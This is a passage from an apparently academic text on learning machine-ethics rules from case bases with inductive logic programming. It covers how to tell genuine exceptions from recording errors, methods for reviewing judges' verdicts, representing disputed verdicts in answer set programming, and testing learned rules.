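The clinic's case base shows why both kinds matter. At a penalty of 1, ILASP left the three genuine exceptions uncovered and added `not abroad` to cover the two mistaken verdicts. A reviewer who checked only the uncovered verdicts would have examined three correct ones and never looked at the faulty forms. At a penalty of 2, the rules covered every verdict, so that reviewer would have had nothing to check. A list that also includes verdicts covered by exceptions contains the same five cases at both settings.

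The list of verdicts that the learner rejects or singles out still omits mistakes that agree with the general rule. Suppose a fourth patient had threatened an identifiable victim, and somebody had recorded "wrong" although the judges found the disclosure permissible. That verdict would look ordinary under the bare rule. A clinic will therefore push its case base towards the general rule if it corrects only the verdicts that deviate from it. Adding a random sample of ordinary verdicts to the list reduces this bias and keeps the judges from knowing which verdicts are under suspicion.

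The length of the list depends on how the program selects suspects. Gamberger and colleagues compared several filters on training sets of about 294 heart patients. One filter flagged every patient whose diagnosis disagreed with rules learned from other patients, an average of 52.6 patients. Their saturation filter, which looks for examples whose removal would shorten the rules, flagged 30.2. A stricter *consensus* version flagged 12.5. It ran the saturation filter on ten overlapping subsets and flagged a patient only if the filter had done so in every subset that included the patient.

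Deleting the flagged patients raised accuracy on new patients from 83.1% to 85.6%, 89.0% and 87.2% respectively, though the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The consensus filter was not the most accurate, but a short list of strong suspects is probably more useful to a human reviewer than a point or two of accuracy.

### Two reviews of heart patients

Gamberger and colleagues then applied the consensus filter to all 327 patients in their data. X-rays of the arteries had confirmed coronary artery disease in 229 of them but not in the other 98. The filter flagged 15 patients. The researchers mixed these with five randomly chosen unflagged patients and asked a physician to assess all 20.

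The physician judged 15 of the 20 patients to be atypical, and the filter had flagged 14 of those. A random choice of 15 would include at least 14 flagged patients only about 0.5% of the time, so the filter was finding unusual patients.

These patients were unusual, but Gamberger and colleagues do not report any wrongly recorded diagnoses. Of the 14, 11 had arteries narrowed to almost exactly the degree that separates "confirmed" from "not confirmed", and the other three had different heart problems, such as valve disease. The physician did find that one patient's measurements came from a test at the wrong level of exertion.

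They thought it reasonable to remove such patients because they wanted rules that describe typical heart disease. Removing similar cases from an ethical case base would be harmful. A patient with valve disease resembles a genuine exception, since a doctor can explain why the usual rule does not fit. A patient near the diagnostic border resembles a close moral call, where people may want guidance most.

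*Ensemble-based noise detection* (Sluban, Gamberger and Lavrač, 2014) presents NoiseRank, a later system designed to help people understand and clean their data. It runs several noise detectors and ranks each example by how many of them flag it. In *Ensemble-Based Noise and Outlier Detection* (Sluban, 2014), a cardiologist re-examined the eight top-ranked patients out of 238.

Only one of the eight cases was a real mistake. Doctors had classified patient 51 as healthy because a warning sign on the heart trace measured 0.8 mm during exercise, below the cut-off of 1 mm. But the patient had exercised only moderately, and the cardiologist expected that normal effort would have produced a reading well over 1 mm. The other seven included an athlete whose fitness kept most readings nearly normal and two people whose severe heart failure had shown up on ultrasound instead.

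Sluban also tried a detector made of 500 decision trees. More than 80% of the trees disagreed with the recorded diagnosis for only two patients. For patient 51, whose diagnosis was the real mistake, 89.6% of the trees disagreed. For the other, one of the patients with severe heart failure, 81.8% disagreed, although the diagnosis was correct. The strength of a learner's disagreement therefore does not separate errors from exceptions.

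This review had a weaker design than the one in 1999. The cardiologist knew that the system had singled out all eight patients, was looking for reasons why, and saw no ordinary patients for comparison. A reviewer who sets out to explain each verdict can usually find an explanation. Two of the patients, for example, had a high reading on a portable monitor that sometimes gives false alarms and a low reading on the more reliable exercise test. Doctors had classified one as healthy and the other as ill, although the "ill" patient had the lower exercise reading. The cardiologist accepted both diagnoses as matters of medical judgment, and may have been right, given everything else in the patients' files.

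### Checking the record

The reviewer should compare both the facts and the verdict in the case base with the original notes. A correct verdict looks deviant if somebody left out a threat or entered "no consent" by mistake.

Errors of this kind can be very common when people or programs translate ordinary language into logic, as they must for a rule learner. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two widely used collections of English sentences paired with logical formulas. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of 275 entries in one collection and 42% of 100 entries in the other. In 17.8% and 51% of the entries, respectively, a sentence allowed more than one defensible formula. To correct a record containing such a sentence, a reviewer must choose an interpretation, and one who knows which interpretation would remove the deviation may be tempted to choose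 it.

A verdict can also be mislabelled even when it was copied correctly. Suppose the form for patients abroad had the "permissible" box where the ordinary form has "wrong", and the clinic's judges ticked it meaning "wrong". The computer file would match the paper form, so a reviewer would have to compare the two forms or ask the judges what they had meant.

### Asking the same judge again

The judge should see the case again, mixed in with others, without being shown the first answer and preferably after a few weeks. The clinic must not reuse the same form, because if its boxes were reversed, the second answer would be reversed too, and the mistake would look like a firm conviction. Asking the judge to give the verdict in a spoken or written sentence avoids this.

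People change their moral verdicts more often than one might expect. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks and judged 60 pairs of patients in each. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time.

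The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people. Participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer.

Carelessness does not seem to be the main cause. Participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one pair, compared with 9.1 for their usual answer. They were also less consistent when the two patients had nearly equal claims by their own standards, which Boerstler and colleagues estimated from their other choices. Participants in this study could go back and change each choice after making it, but did so less than 2% of the time, so asking "Are you sure?" straight away is a poor substitute for asking again later.

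Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, more often on pairs with difficult trade-offs. Some came to rely more heavily on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have worked out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to collect reasons as well.

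These figures help to interpret a reversal. Suppose a judge gives her less usual answer to a close case 13% of the time, independently at each sitting. Two sittings will disagree with probability 2 × 0.13 × 0.87, or about 23%. For a clear case, where the rate is 1%, the probability is about 2%. A single reversal is therefore weak evidence of a recording error if the case is close, and much stronger evidence if it is clear. If she gives the new answer at every further sitting, the first was probably a slip or a recording error. If her answers keep changing, she has no settled verdict to record.

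Participants in both studies were members of the public making hypothetical choices, so experienced clinicians might be more consistent. But a consistent verdict can still be wrong, because a judge who has misunderstood the clinic's policy will make the same mistake at every sitting.

When the clinic asks its judges again, they confirm all three verdicts that involved a threat and a victim. But they now judge that both disclosures about patients abroad were wrong, and say so again at a third sitting. Since the original verdicts on both disclosures came from the same form, the reviewer examines it and finds the reversed boxes. The clinic should then check every other verdict from that form, including any that agree with the general rule, though there are none in this case base.

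### Asking for a reason

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested in *VariErr NLI* whether annotators' reasons for their labels can separate mistakes from legitimate differences. The task did not involve ethics. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first made the second true, false or neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each.

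At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations made sense for its label. They saw their own explanations and everyone else's, with the names removed. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. This is close to defining a mistaken verdict as one that its judge would withdraw on reflection.

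By this test, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors, or about 15%. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per pair of sentences, so removing errors did not remove all the variation. In one error, an annotator justified the label for a passage about Jesuits in Asia by writing that both sentences suggest "the speaker does not understand". Neither sentence mentions a speaker, so the explanation probably belonged to a different item. All four annotators rejected it, including the one who had written it. Without the explanation, the label would have looked like an odd opinion.

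The method is biased in difficult cases. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, with odds about 0.68 times those on other items. People may defend a doubtful verdict because the case is unclear enough to allow it. Some annotators may also have given up a sound minority view, because they reread their explanations alongside everyone else's and saw that nobody else shared it. A clinic can reduce this risk by having judges reconsider their own reasons before they see anyone else's.

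A plausible reason is also easy to produce. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) asked four language models to explain the possible labels for the same 500 pairs, and allowed them to decline if a label had no reasonable justification. Three of the models justified all three labels for every pair, while the human annotators had supported an average of 1.76 labels per pair. If a model can defend "true", "false" and "neither" for the same sentences, its argument for one of them is very weak evidence that the verdict is right.

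A better test is to apply a judge's reason to other cases. The clinic's judges might say that the doctor could prevent serious harm by warning a particular person. This reason applies to all three genuine exceptions and to none of the 95 disclosures marked "wrong". If a judge had defended the verdicts on patients abroad by saying that those patients would never find out, the reviewer could ask whether doctors may also disclose the secrets of patients at home who would never find out.

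Asking a judge for a reason can change her verdict. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, a 2025 interview study on kidney allocation, describes two participants who changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents matter when the interviewer asked them why. The clinic should therefore get the repeat verdict before asking for a reason. If the verdict changes after she is asked, the judge may have noticed an error, or she may have dropped a sound intuition that she could not put into words. Asking her again at a later sitting shows at least whether the change lasts.

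### Looking for a missing feature

A correct verdict may look mistaken only because a feature is missing, as with the jet that FOLD listed by name. Sluban gives the example of 464 newspaper articles about the Kenyan elections of December 2007, each labelled as coming from the Kenyan or the Western press. A linguist reviewed the ten that NoiseRank ranked as most suspicious.

Three articles from Kenyan newspapers read like Western ones. A Canadian journalist wrote one, a British psychologist wrote another, and the third quoted Western newspapers at length. Their labels were correct, but the data did not include the author's background or the sources of the quotations. Two other articles were mistakes in the collection. One reported an unrelated robbery, and the other was a file of more than 400 pages that combined many articles. Of the rest, two were opinion pieces, two were extremely short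 notices, and the linguist was unsure about the last one.

The reviewer can begin by asking the judge what else she would want to know. In the kidney interviews, four participants said they needed more information, which might change their initial judgment. Asking this open question is safer than suggesting a feature, because a judge may agree to a suggestion just to make sense of her earlier verdict.

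Adding a new feature can also preserve a mistake, as the driving example with the alarmed passengers showed. The reviewer should ask somebody who does not know the verdicts to record the feature for ordinary cases as well. If the feature is just as common among disclosures that everyone considers wrong, it does not explain the deviant verdict by itself. But the lack of an obvious feature does not prove an error, since the judge may have responded to something that nobody wrote down.

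### Changing one feature at a time

Once the reviewer has a possible explanation, the judges can consider invented cases that differ from the original in one respect. For a disclosure with a serious threat and an identifiable victim, the reviewer might remove the threat, remove the victim, or move the patient abroad. If the exception is genuine, the verdict should change to "wrong" without the threat or the victim, but stay "permissible" with the patient abroad. In the original cases of patients abroad, moving the patient home should make no difference, because the judges consider the disclosure wrong in both places.

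It is safer to start from the deviant case and remove features than to start from an ordinary case and add them one at a time. If the reviewer added only a threat, or only an identifiable victim, to an ordinary wrongful disclosure, the verdict would still be "wrong". A reviewer who tested the features only in this way would conclude that neither matters, even though the two together change the verdict.

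A change of verdict could also be ordinary inconsistency, so the reviewer should include some identical copies of the case for comparison. Suppose a judge answers "wrong" 87% of the time and "permissible" 13% of the time, whether or not the case has a particular feature. There is still about an 11% chance that she will answer "permissible" with the feature and "wrong" without it. The chance that three such judges will all do so independently is about 0.14%.

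If a judge sees an invented pair of descriptions side by side, and they differ only in the patient's location, she may assume that the location must matter. Presenting them in separate sittings makes this less likely. She may also fill in details, such as assuming that police cannot reach a patient abroad who has made a threat. Her verdict would then depend on whether police can reach the patient, not on the location itself, so the reviewer should ask what she assumed.

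### Asking other judges

Other judges should see the facts and give their own verdict before they learn the original verdict or its reasons, so that their answers stay independent. They can then read the reasons and reconsider, which helps to distinguish a lasting dispute from a difference that arose because one judge overlooked something.

In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 (where 1 is perfect) after they removed each explanation that its own writer rejected. It rose to 0.69 when they instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. That larger increase is partly automatic, since discarding unpopular labels is bound to raise agreement, and it does not show that the discarded labels were wrong.

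The annotators were nevertheless fairly good at spotting each other's mistakes. Of the 100 labels with the least support from other annotators, 47 were errors that the annotators who gave them had withdrawn, compared with about 15 in a random selection of 100. Ranking the labels by how many of 100 crowdworkers had chosen them in an earlier project found only 35. The crowdworkers had not read the explanations, so part of the annotators' advantage may come from reading them rather than from expertise.

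Peers can also support a reason that its author has abandoned. One text stated that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprinted insert. An annotator decided that this contradicted the claim that inserts can cost as much as $5, but later withdrew the label, presumably because a low minimum does not rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three annotators still accepted the explanation. If the clinic had gone by majority support, it would have kept a verdict that the annotator who made it had withdrawn.

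Chew and colleagues propose a way to tell whether disagreement reflects difficult cases or different standards. They measure how much the acceptance of a label depends on the item, the person judging it, and the pair of people involved. If the item matters most, some cases are hard for everyone. If certain pairs consistently accept or reject each other's labels, they may be applying different standards. In these data, items and judges both mattered a great deal, and pairs also mattered.

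Chew and colleagues warn that this pattern does not prove several answers are correct. Two annotators may agree because they share a bad shortcut or the same training, and a split may be between experts and novices. The method also needs many overlapping judgments, so a clinic with five deviant verdicts would have to ask about the reasons directly. If judges from different backgrounds know the same facts, understand each other's reasons and still disagree, the clinic should record the verdict as disputed rather than keep asking until one side gives in.

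### Language models as reviewers

A language model can help people decide which cases to review first. Brunello and colleagues used models to label each logical formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain, with "uncertain" also covering ambiguous sentences. In the larger collection, one model marked only about 3% of the correct formulas as incorrect. By starting with the formulas that the model rejected, reviewers could bring the data to 90% accuracy after checking fewer than 20% of the entries, compared with more than 76% without this guidance.

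Most of those formulas have a right answer that logicians can check. Where several answers may be legitimate, the results are more mixed. GPT-4 ranked the labels in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' data by how suspicious they were, after reading the explanations. Its top 100 included 46 errors, almost as many as the human annotators found, but it did considerably worse over the whole ranking. The smaller models that Zuo and colleagues tested did much worse, some hardly better than chance.

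Zuo and colleagues also removed the labels that their models rejected and trained two small language models on the remaining data. By one measure, this improved predictions of how 100 crowdworkers had labelled other sentences, whereas removing the errors that people had identified in their own labels did not. But a label can be correct even if few crowdworkers chose it. Zuo and colleagues warn that their method could marginalise minority perspectives, and suggest keeping low-scoring labels for further review.

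*Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) found that the models of the time were less accurate than human experts on five datasets from three specialist fields, although they improved when several models discussed a case. Stronger models may close that gap, but they still could not tell from the clinic's file what the judges had meant to tick, because the file does not record it.

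Models may be most useful for directing experts' attention. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the written instructions that language models follow when they label transcripts of tutoring sessions. They found cases on which several models disagreed and compared three ways for experts to help. The models matched expert labels 64.9% of the time after experts labelled these cases and gave reasons, 60.5% at best after experts answered questions about the disagreements, and 57.8% after experts edited a draft of the instructions. The clinic's ethicists might likewise contribute more by judging difficult cases and explaining their verdicts than by editing the learned rules.

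### The corrected case base

After the review, the clinic changes the two verdicts on patients abroad to "wrong". Of the 100 disclosures without consent, 97 now have the verdict "wrong" and three "permissible", and every verdict on file is correct. The four hypotheses score as follows in ILASP:

| Exceptions in the rules | Length | Verdicts uncovered | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 3 | **5** | 8 |
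| patient abroad | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| threat and victim | 6 | 0 | 6 | **6** |
| both | 7 | 2 | 9 | 11 |

After the errors are corrected, adding the false exception no longer lowers the score at any penalty. But at a penalty of 1, the bare rule's score of 5 is still lower than the correct rules' 6, so ILASP discards the rare exception for threats. MaxSynth, whose penalty is always 1, would discard it too. At a penalty of 2, ILASP prefers the correct rules, which score 6 while the bare rule scores 8.

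An accuracy threshold can even make the results worse. Before the correction, the simple learner found the right rules at a threshold of 0.97. After it, the bare rule is right about exactly 97 of 100 disclosures, so it meets that threshold and the learner writes no exception. Any higher threshold, up to and including 1, gives the correct rules. A strict learner now also gets everything right.

The clinic therefore needs to reconsider its settings after a review. The exception lowers ILASP's score once the penalty exceeds 4/3, which corresponds to an error rate below about 6% if each condition takes 3 bits. The random sample of ordinary verdicts can help justify such a penalty. If the true error rate were 6% or more, the chance of finding no mistakes in a random check of 50 verdicts would be less than 5%. The clinic would learn very little from checking five, because even at a 6% error rate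 the chance of finding no mistakes would be almost three in four.

Alternatively, the clinic could raise the penalty to 2 for only the three verdicts that passed the review. The bare rule would then score 8 and the correct rules 6. Before the correction, raising the penalty for those three verdicts would not have been enough.

A random sample can easily miss a fault that affects only a few cases. If another unusual form had produced two of the 195 ordinary verdicts, a sample of 50 would miss both about 55% of the time. The clinic should also check at least one verdict from every version of the form and from every judge.

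## Keeping disputed verdicts visible and testing the finished rules

Some verdicts remain disputed after a review. Suppose the clinic adds a case, d201, in which a patient threatened to kill "somebody on the night shift" at a former workplace, where six people work nights. The doctor warned the manager without the patient's consent. Three of the clinic's judges think a group of six is small enough for the victim to count as identifiable, and three do not. They still disagree after hearing each other's reasons.

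If the clinic left d201 out of the case base, the question would not stay open. With no `victim` on file, negation as failure makes the exception for threats fail, so the rules would classify the disclosure as wrong, against the view of half the judges and without anyone having decided the matter.

### Letting both answers stand

Answer set programming can keep both answers with one extra line:

```
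wrong :- not consent, not ab.
ab :- threat, victim.
{ victim } :- group.
```

The last line is a *choice rule*, which lets an answer set include `victim` or leave it out when the case involves a small group. For d201, the program has one answer set in which the disclosure is permissible and one in which it is wrong. Without a serious threat, both answer sets would contain `wrong`, so the dispute is visible only when it affects the verdict.

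*XAI-LAW* uses choice rules for vague terms in the Italian Criminal Code. For example, the difference between robbery and theft by snatching can depend on how closely an object adhered to the victim's body, which the law does not quantify. The program has an answer set for each level of adherence, and new evidence, such as a photograph of a handbag, can rule some of them out. *XAI-LAW* suggests that a judge could accept whatever holds in every answer set and examine more closely anything that holds in only a few.

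They wrote the code's articles into the program by hand and used ILASP to learn further rules from past judgments, such as the rule that slapping someone counts as causing damage. In Italy, past judgments can guide a court but do not become part of the code. The program therefore adds the marker `using_judgment` to the answer set whenever a learned rule applies, so that users can see that the conclusion does not rest on the articles alone. A clinic could similarly mark rules it learned from its own verdicts to distinguish them from those in a professional code.

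Another marker, `contradiction`, flags rulings that clash. In 2008, Italy's Court of Cassation classed neck pain as an illness, which allows a conviction for personal injury. In 2022, a court in Bari held that it was only pain. One legal maxim favours the more recent ruling and another favours the higher court's, so the maxims do not settle the conflict and the program reports it.

With these methods, somebody still has to choose between the verdicts. A doctor who asks about d201 gets two answers and may have only minutes to act. Choice rules can also hide errors during learning, because ILASP counts a verdict as covered if one answer set agrees with it. The rule `{ ab } :- abroad.` would cover the two mistaken verdicts on patients abroad as well as any later, correct ones, making an error caused by a faulty form look like a moral dispute. It is safer for people to write choice rules after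 a review than to let the learner propose them.

### Ranking the answers

A *weak constraint* makes an answer set more costly without ruling it out. If one judge changed sides and the split on d201 became four to two in favour of "permissible", the clinic could add:

```
:~ threat, group, wrong. [4]
:~ threat, group, not wrong. [2]
```

The answer set with `wrong` now has a penalty of 4, because it contradicts four judges, and the other has a penalty of 2. The solver selects the one with the lower penalty, so the doctor gets a single answer. But the doctor won't see the minority view unless the program also displays the second answer and both penalties. Somebody also has to justify the weights. Counting each judge once gives them all equal weight, and an even split leaves a tie.

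The clinic could instead attach a degree of certainty to each rule. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models*, give the first definition of how to learn such rules from examples. The degrees can be numbers or words, such as "slightly" and "highly", as long as they have an order. They are not probabilities. A conclusion is only as certain as the weakest link in its derivation, and if several rules support it, the strongest derivation counts. For d201, the clinic might write:

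```
(ab :- threat, victim,  1)
(victim :- group,  0.5)
```

If the threat and the group are certain, `victim` holds to degree 0.5, and so does `ab`.

In Hu and colleagues' definition, `not ab` fails if `ab` holds to any degree. An exception with a certainty of 0.1 would therefore block the default conclusion `wrong` as completely as one with a certainty of 1. The answer set would still show the low degree next to `ab`, but a doctor who looked only for `wrong` would miss it.

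The learner also needs examples whose outcomes have degrees. In a medical illustration by Hu and colleagues, the learner must find a missing rule about when a patient takes a particular medicine, using outcomes such as "relief, 0.7". Ethicists would have to grade their conclusions in the same way. The experiments used randomly generated programs without degrees, so they do not show how well the method learns graded rules.

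### Precedents that conflict

Legal theorists have studied a similar problem, because courts must follow earlier decisions even when those decisions conflict. A standard approach represents each past case as a set of factors, each favouring one side. A decision shows that the court ranked its reason above every opposing factor in that case, and later courts must not contradict this ranking. If the past cases already contradict each other, no decision can make the whole set consistent, so a strict reading would forbid every possible ruling.

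*Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) studies a weaker requirement, suggested by John Horty, that a new decision may not add new contradictions to the case base. Canavotto proves that under this requirement a court always has at least one permitted decision and never has to decide for both sides.

One of her examples concerns people who have moved abroad and want to change where they pay income tax:

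- Mr. A had a permanent job abroad but had spent only a month there. His home country won because of the short stay.
- Mrs. B had also spent only a month abroad. She had a permanent job and a bank account there, and won because of the job.
- Mr. C has a permanent job abroad, has spent a month there and still owns a house at home.

The first two decisions conflict because the reason that decided each one was judged too weak in the other. The court can still reach a definite answer without deleting either precedent, and Mr. C must lose. Under Mr. A's case, a job is not enough after so short a stay, and Mrs. B's case cannot help Mr. C because she, unlike him, had no house at home.

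In other cases, the precedents permit both decisions. Canavotto then suggests comparing how many precedents support and defeat each one. A decision is better if it has fewer defeaters than its rival and at least as many supporters.

This approach suits disputed verdicts better than mistaken ones. Suppose the clinic had never corrected the two verdicts on patients abroad, and ten later verdicts on similar patients were all "wrong". For the next such patient, "wrong" would have ten supporters and two defeaters, and "permissible" would have the reverse. The comparison favours "wrong", but the rules would still permit disclosure because each mistaken verdict still counts as a precedent. The clinic should therefore correct known errors before it applies a method that never deletes anything.

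In *A Bayesian View of the Result Model*, Morello and Ciabattoni apply the same legal ideas to machine ethics. They imagine a robot whose decisions must follow its users' answers to questionnaires about particular situations. Users may have different values, the same user may decide a borderline case differently on different days, and the questionnaire may leave out an important distinction.

Their method estimates how far to trust each precedent. If later cases followed it r times and went against it s times, its average estimated reliability is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2). A precedent that eight of ten later cases followed gets 0.75. This helps discount decisions that others rarely follow, but it cannot detect a shared error. The two mistaken verdicts on patients abroad confirm each other, so each gets 2/3. The three genuine exceptions also confirm one another, and each gets 3/4 only because there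 are more of them.

### What abstaining costs

The simplest way to avoid taking sides is for the program to give no verdict and refer the case to a person. In *The Result Model under Inconsistent Knowledge*, Morello, Ciabattoni and Gray measured how this affects performance on 201 US court decisions about whether police had enough suspicion of drug offences to prolong a motorist's detention. They compared several methods over 30 random splits of the cases. The scores average F₁ over the two possible outcomes. The last column gives the score after they assigned the more common outcome to every case left without a verdict.

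| Method | Cases answered | Score on answered cases | Score with gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only if all applicable precedents agree | 68.7% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Follow the majority of precedents | 82.9% | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Weigh precedents by reliability | 85.9% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Random forest, a standard statistical learner | 100% | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The cautious method did best on the cases it answered, partly because these were easier, but it left almost a third unanswered. The method that weighed precedents could decide conflicts and ties, so the 14% of cases it left open presumably had no applicable precedent. In the other 17% or so that the cautious method left unanswered, the precedents disagreed.

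The reliability method also estimates its confidence in each answer, which was sometimes low even when the precedents all agreed. When Morello and colleagues made the method abstain on its least confident answers, it dropped many cases whose precedents all agreed and kept some whose precedents conflicted. A program that refers cases to people only when the precedents conflict may therefore refer the wrong ones.

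If the clinic's program abstains on d201 and the doctor does nothing, the threatened workers receive no warning, just as if the verdict had been "wrong". The clinic needs to decide in advance who will answer such referrals, how quickly, and what the doctor should do if nobody replies.

### What overall accuracy hides

The clinic should test its rules before using them, but accuracy, the most common measure, is a poor guide. The general rule alone now scores 97% on the original 100 disclosures without consent, even though it would forbid every warning to a potential victim.

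A better test uses a case base in which the testers know which deviant verdicts are exceptions and which are errors, because they planted both:

1. The testers write a general rule and several exceptions, some rarer or more complicated than others.
2. They generate cases, including features that have nothing to do with the right answer, and label every case by these rules.
3. They reverse some verdicts at random. They also reverse every verdict in certain groups, such as all patients abroad, to imitate a faulty form or a shared misunderstanding.
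4. They run the learner without telling it what they changed.
5. They check the learned rules against the changed verdicts and against new, correctly labelled cases.

The testers should report two results. The *share of exceptions recovered* is the fraction of planted exceptions that the learned rules apply correctly. The *share of errors adopted* is the fraction of planted false verdicts that the rules reproduce. The testers should report the second share separately for random and systematic errors.

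The testers should count a planted exception as recovered only if the learned rules are right about both the cases in the exception and neighbouring cases, which meet one of its conditions but not the other. If they checked only the cases in the exception, a learner that replaced "a serious threat to an identifiable victim" with "any serious threat" would pass, because it would be right about all of them.

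Neither share is useful alone, because a learner that fits everything recovers every exception it can express, and one that ignores all deviant verdicts adopts no errors. The following figures are invented to show how the measures work. The training file has 1,000 disclosures without consent, including ten kinds of exception with three cases each, 20 random errors, and 20 systematic errors in ten groups of two. As at the clinic, each kind of exception takes two conditions to describe and each group of systematic errors takes one. Accuracy is measured on 1,000 new cases of the same kinds, all correctly labelled.

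| Learner (invented figures) | Accuracy on new cases | Exceptions recovered | Random errors adopted | Systematic errors adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rule only | 97.0% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Must fit every verdict | 97.0% | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Finite penalty | 97.0% | 6 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Finite penalty, after people review the verdicts | 99.5% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

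The first three learners each get 30 new cases wrong, but not the same 30. The general rule gets all 30 exceptional cases wrong. The strict learner gets 20 cases wrong by following the systematic errors, and 10 more because the exceptions it added for random errors also apply to ordinary cases. The learner with a finite penalty gets 12 cases wrong by missing four exceptions, and 18 by following nine of the ten groups of systematic errors.

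Ten planted exceptions are too few to estimate a learner's recovery rate precisely. If the learner recovers six of them, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Testers would need around 400 planted exceptions, spread over many generated case bases, to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points.

The testers can also make the exceptions and the systematic errors equally large and equally easy to describe, and decide at random which groups are which. A learner that has only the file will then, on average, recover exceptions and adopt systematic errors at the same rate. If a review leads the learner to recover more exceptions and adopt fewer errors, the gap between the two rates measures what the review contributed.

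### How close published tests have come

No published ethics system appears to have gone through this whole test. The closest is the system in Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit's *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), which is designed to learn how strongly various reasons count for or against an action. The model includes *undercutters*, which work much like exceptions because they cancel a reason entirely. For instance, if your mother releases you from a promise, the promise no longer gives you a reason to act.

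Alcaraz and colleagues generated 500 artificial cases from a model with 50 considerations and used 200 of them for training. They then gave each training case a 10% to 40% chance of having its correct answer replaced with a random one. Average accuracy on the other 300 cases stayed above 90%, even at the highest noise level.

This is impressive, but the learner was given the complete structure of each case, including which considerations were undercutters and what they cancelled, and had to learn only the weights. An undercutter with any positive weight cancels its reason completely, so the learner could hardly miss a planted exception, and it had no way to invent one. When Alcaraz and colleagues skipped learning and gave every consideration the same weight, accuracy was already between 62% and 73%. They also planted only random errors and reported only overall accuracy.

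*Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) tested something closer to systematic error. Following a questionnaire from research on moral development, it gave a norm-learning program testimony that contradicted moral conclusions. With built-in moral axioms, the program still judged moral situations correctly and could learn ordinary conventions. But the axioms could also block a genuine exception they did not anticipate, so a full test would also have to measure how well the program recovers such exceptions.

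*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) planted norms in simulated farming communities and observed which ones a newcomer learned from other agents' behaviour, rather than from verdicts. The newcomer picked up most of the norms within 300 steps, but often concluded that there was no duty to clean the river, because the agents with this duty sometimes neglected it. It also learned some prohibitions that did not exist, because no agent had happened to do what they forbade. These failures correspond roughly to a missed exception and an adopted error, respectively.

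The ILP systems in ethics and law have less evidence of this kind. Anderson and Anderson planted no errors when they tested GenEth. Law, Russo and Broda did plant errors when they tested ILASP, but only random ones, and on tasks outside ethics. *XAI-LAW* used about 22 judgments in most of its tests and 70 in the largest. It reports learning times, which ranged from 0.2 seconds to about nine minutes, but not the rules' accuracy.

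### Changing the settings

With real cases, nobody knows which deviant verdicts are genuine exceptions, so the clinic cannot calculate either share. It can still run the learner at many penalties or thresholds and record at which settings each exception appears.

On the clinic's original file, ILASP adds the exception for patients abroad once the penalty exceeds 1/2, but adds the exception for threats only once it exceeds 4/3. The clinic should discuss any exception that appears at some penalties and not others before it chooses a penalty. It shouldn't trust an exception just because it appears at most penalties, since the false exception for patients abroad appears at more of them than the genuine exception for threats.

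Another useful test is to remove one source of verdicts at a time, such as a judge or a version of the form. An exception that disappears when one source is removed may still be genuine, but no other source has confirmed it.

Some learners return one hypothesis even when several are equally good. Suppose the clinic's forms also recorded whether the patient owned a weapon. If all three patients who threatened an identifiable victim did, and none of the ten who made other threats did, these two exceptions would fit the file equally well and have the same length:

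```
ab :- threat, victim.
ab :- threat, weapon.
```

The learner might return either hypothesis. To look for such alternatives, the clinic can exclude the first hypothesis, run the learner again, and search for cases on which the two disagree. Here, it would ask the judges about an unarmed patient who threatens a named neighbour, and about an armed patient who threatens nobody in particular. Until the judges answer, the program should refer such cases to a person.

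Near ties deserve the same treatment, since an arbitrary choice about how to count conditions may be the only reason a hypothesis scores one point worse than the best.

### A record of overruled verdicts

The clinic should publish a list of the verdicts its rules do not follow, with the reason for each. Otherwise, a judge may never learn that the clinic has set her verdict aside, and nobody can challenge the decision. Like the list for the review, the published list should also include the verdicts behind each exception.

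Some entries might look like this (d202 is another invented case):

| Case | Judges' verdict | Verdict under the rules | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d41, d42 | "permissible" on file, now "wrong" | wrong | corrected | The form for patients abroad had its boxes reversed, and the judges confirmed what they had meant. |
| d1 and two others | permissible | permissible | exception | The doctor could prevent serious harm by warning a particular person. |
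| d201 | three "permissible", three "wrong" | both answers | disputed | The judges disagree about whether six people count as an identifiable victim. |
| d202 | one "permissible", five "wrong" | wrong | overruled | One judge argued that the patient would never find out. The others replied that this would excuse almost any secret disclosure. |

The last two entries need different labels because the clinic has taken a side on d202 but not on d201. The judge who was overruled on d202 has not withdrawn her verdict, so listing it as a recording error would be misleading. Each entry should also state who made the decision, when, and what new evidence would reopen it.

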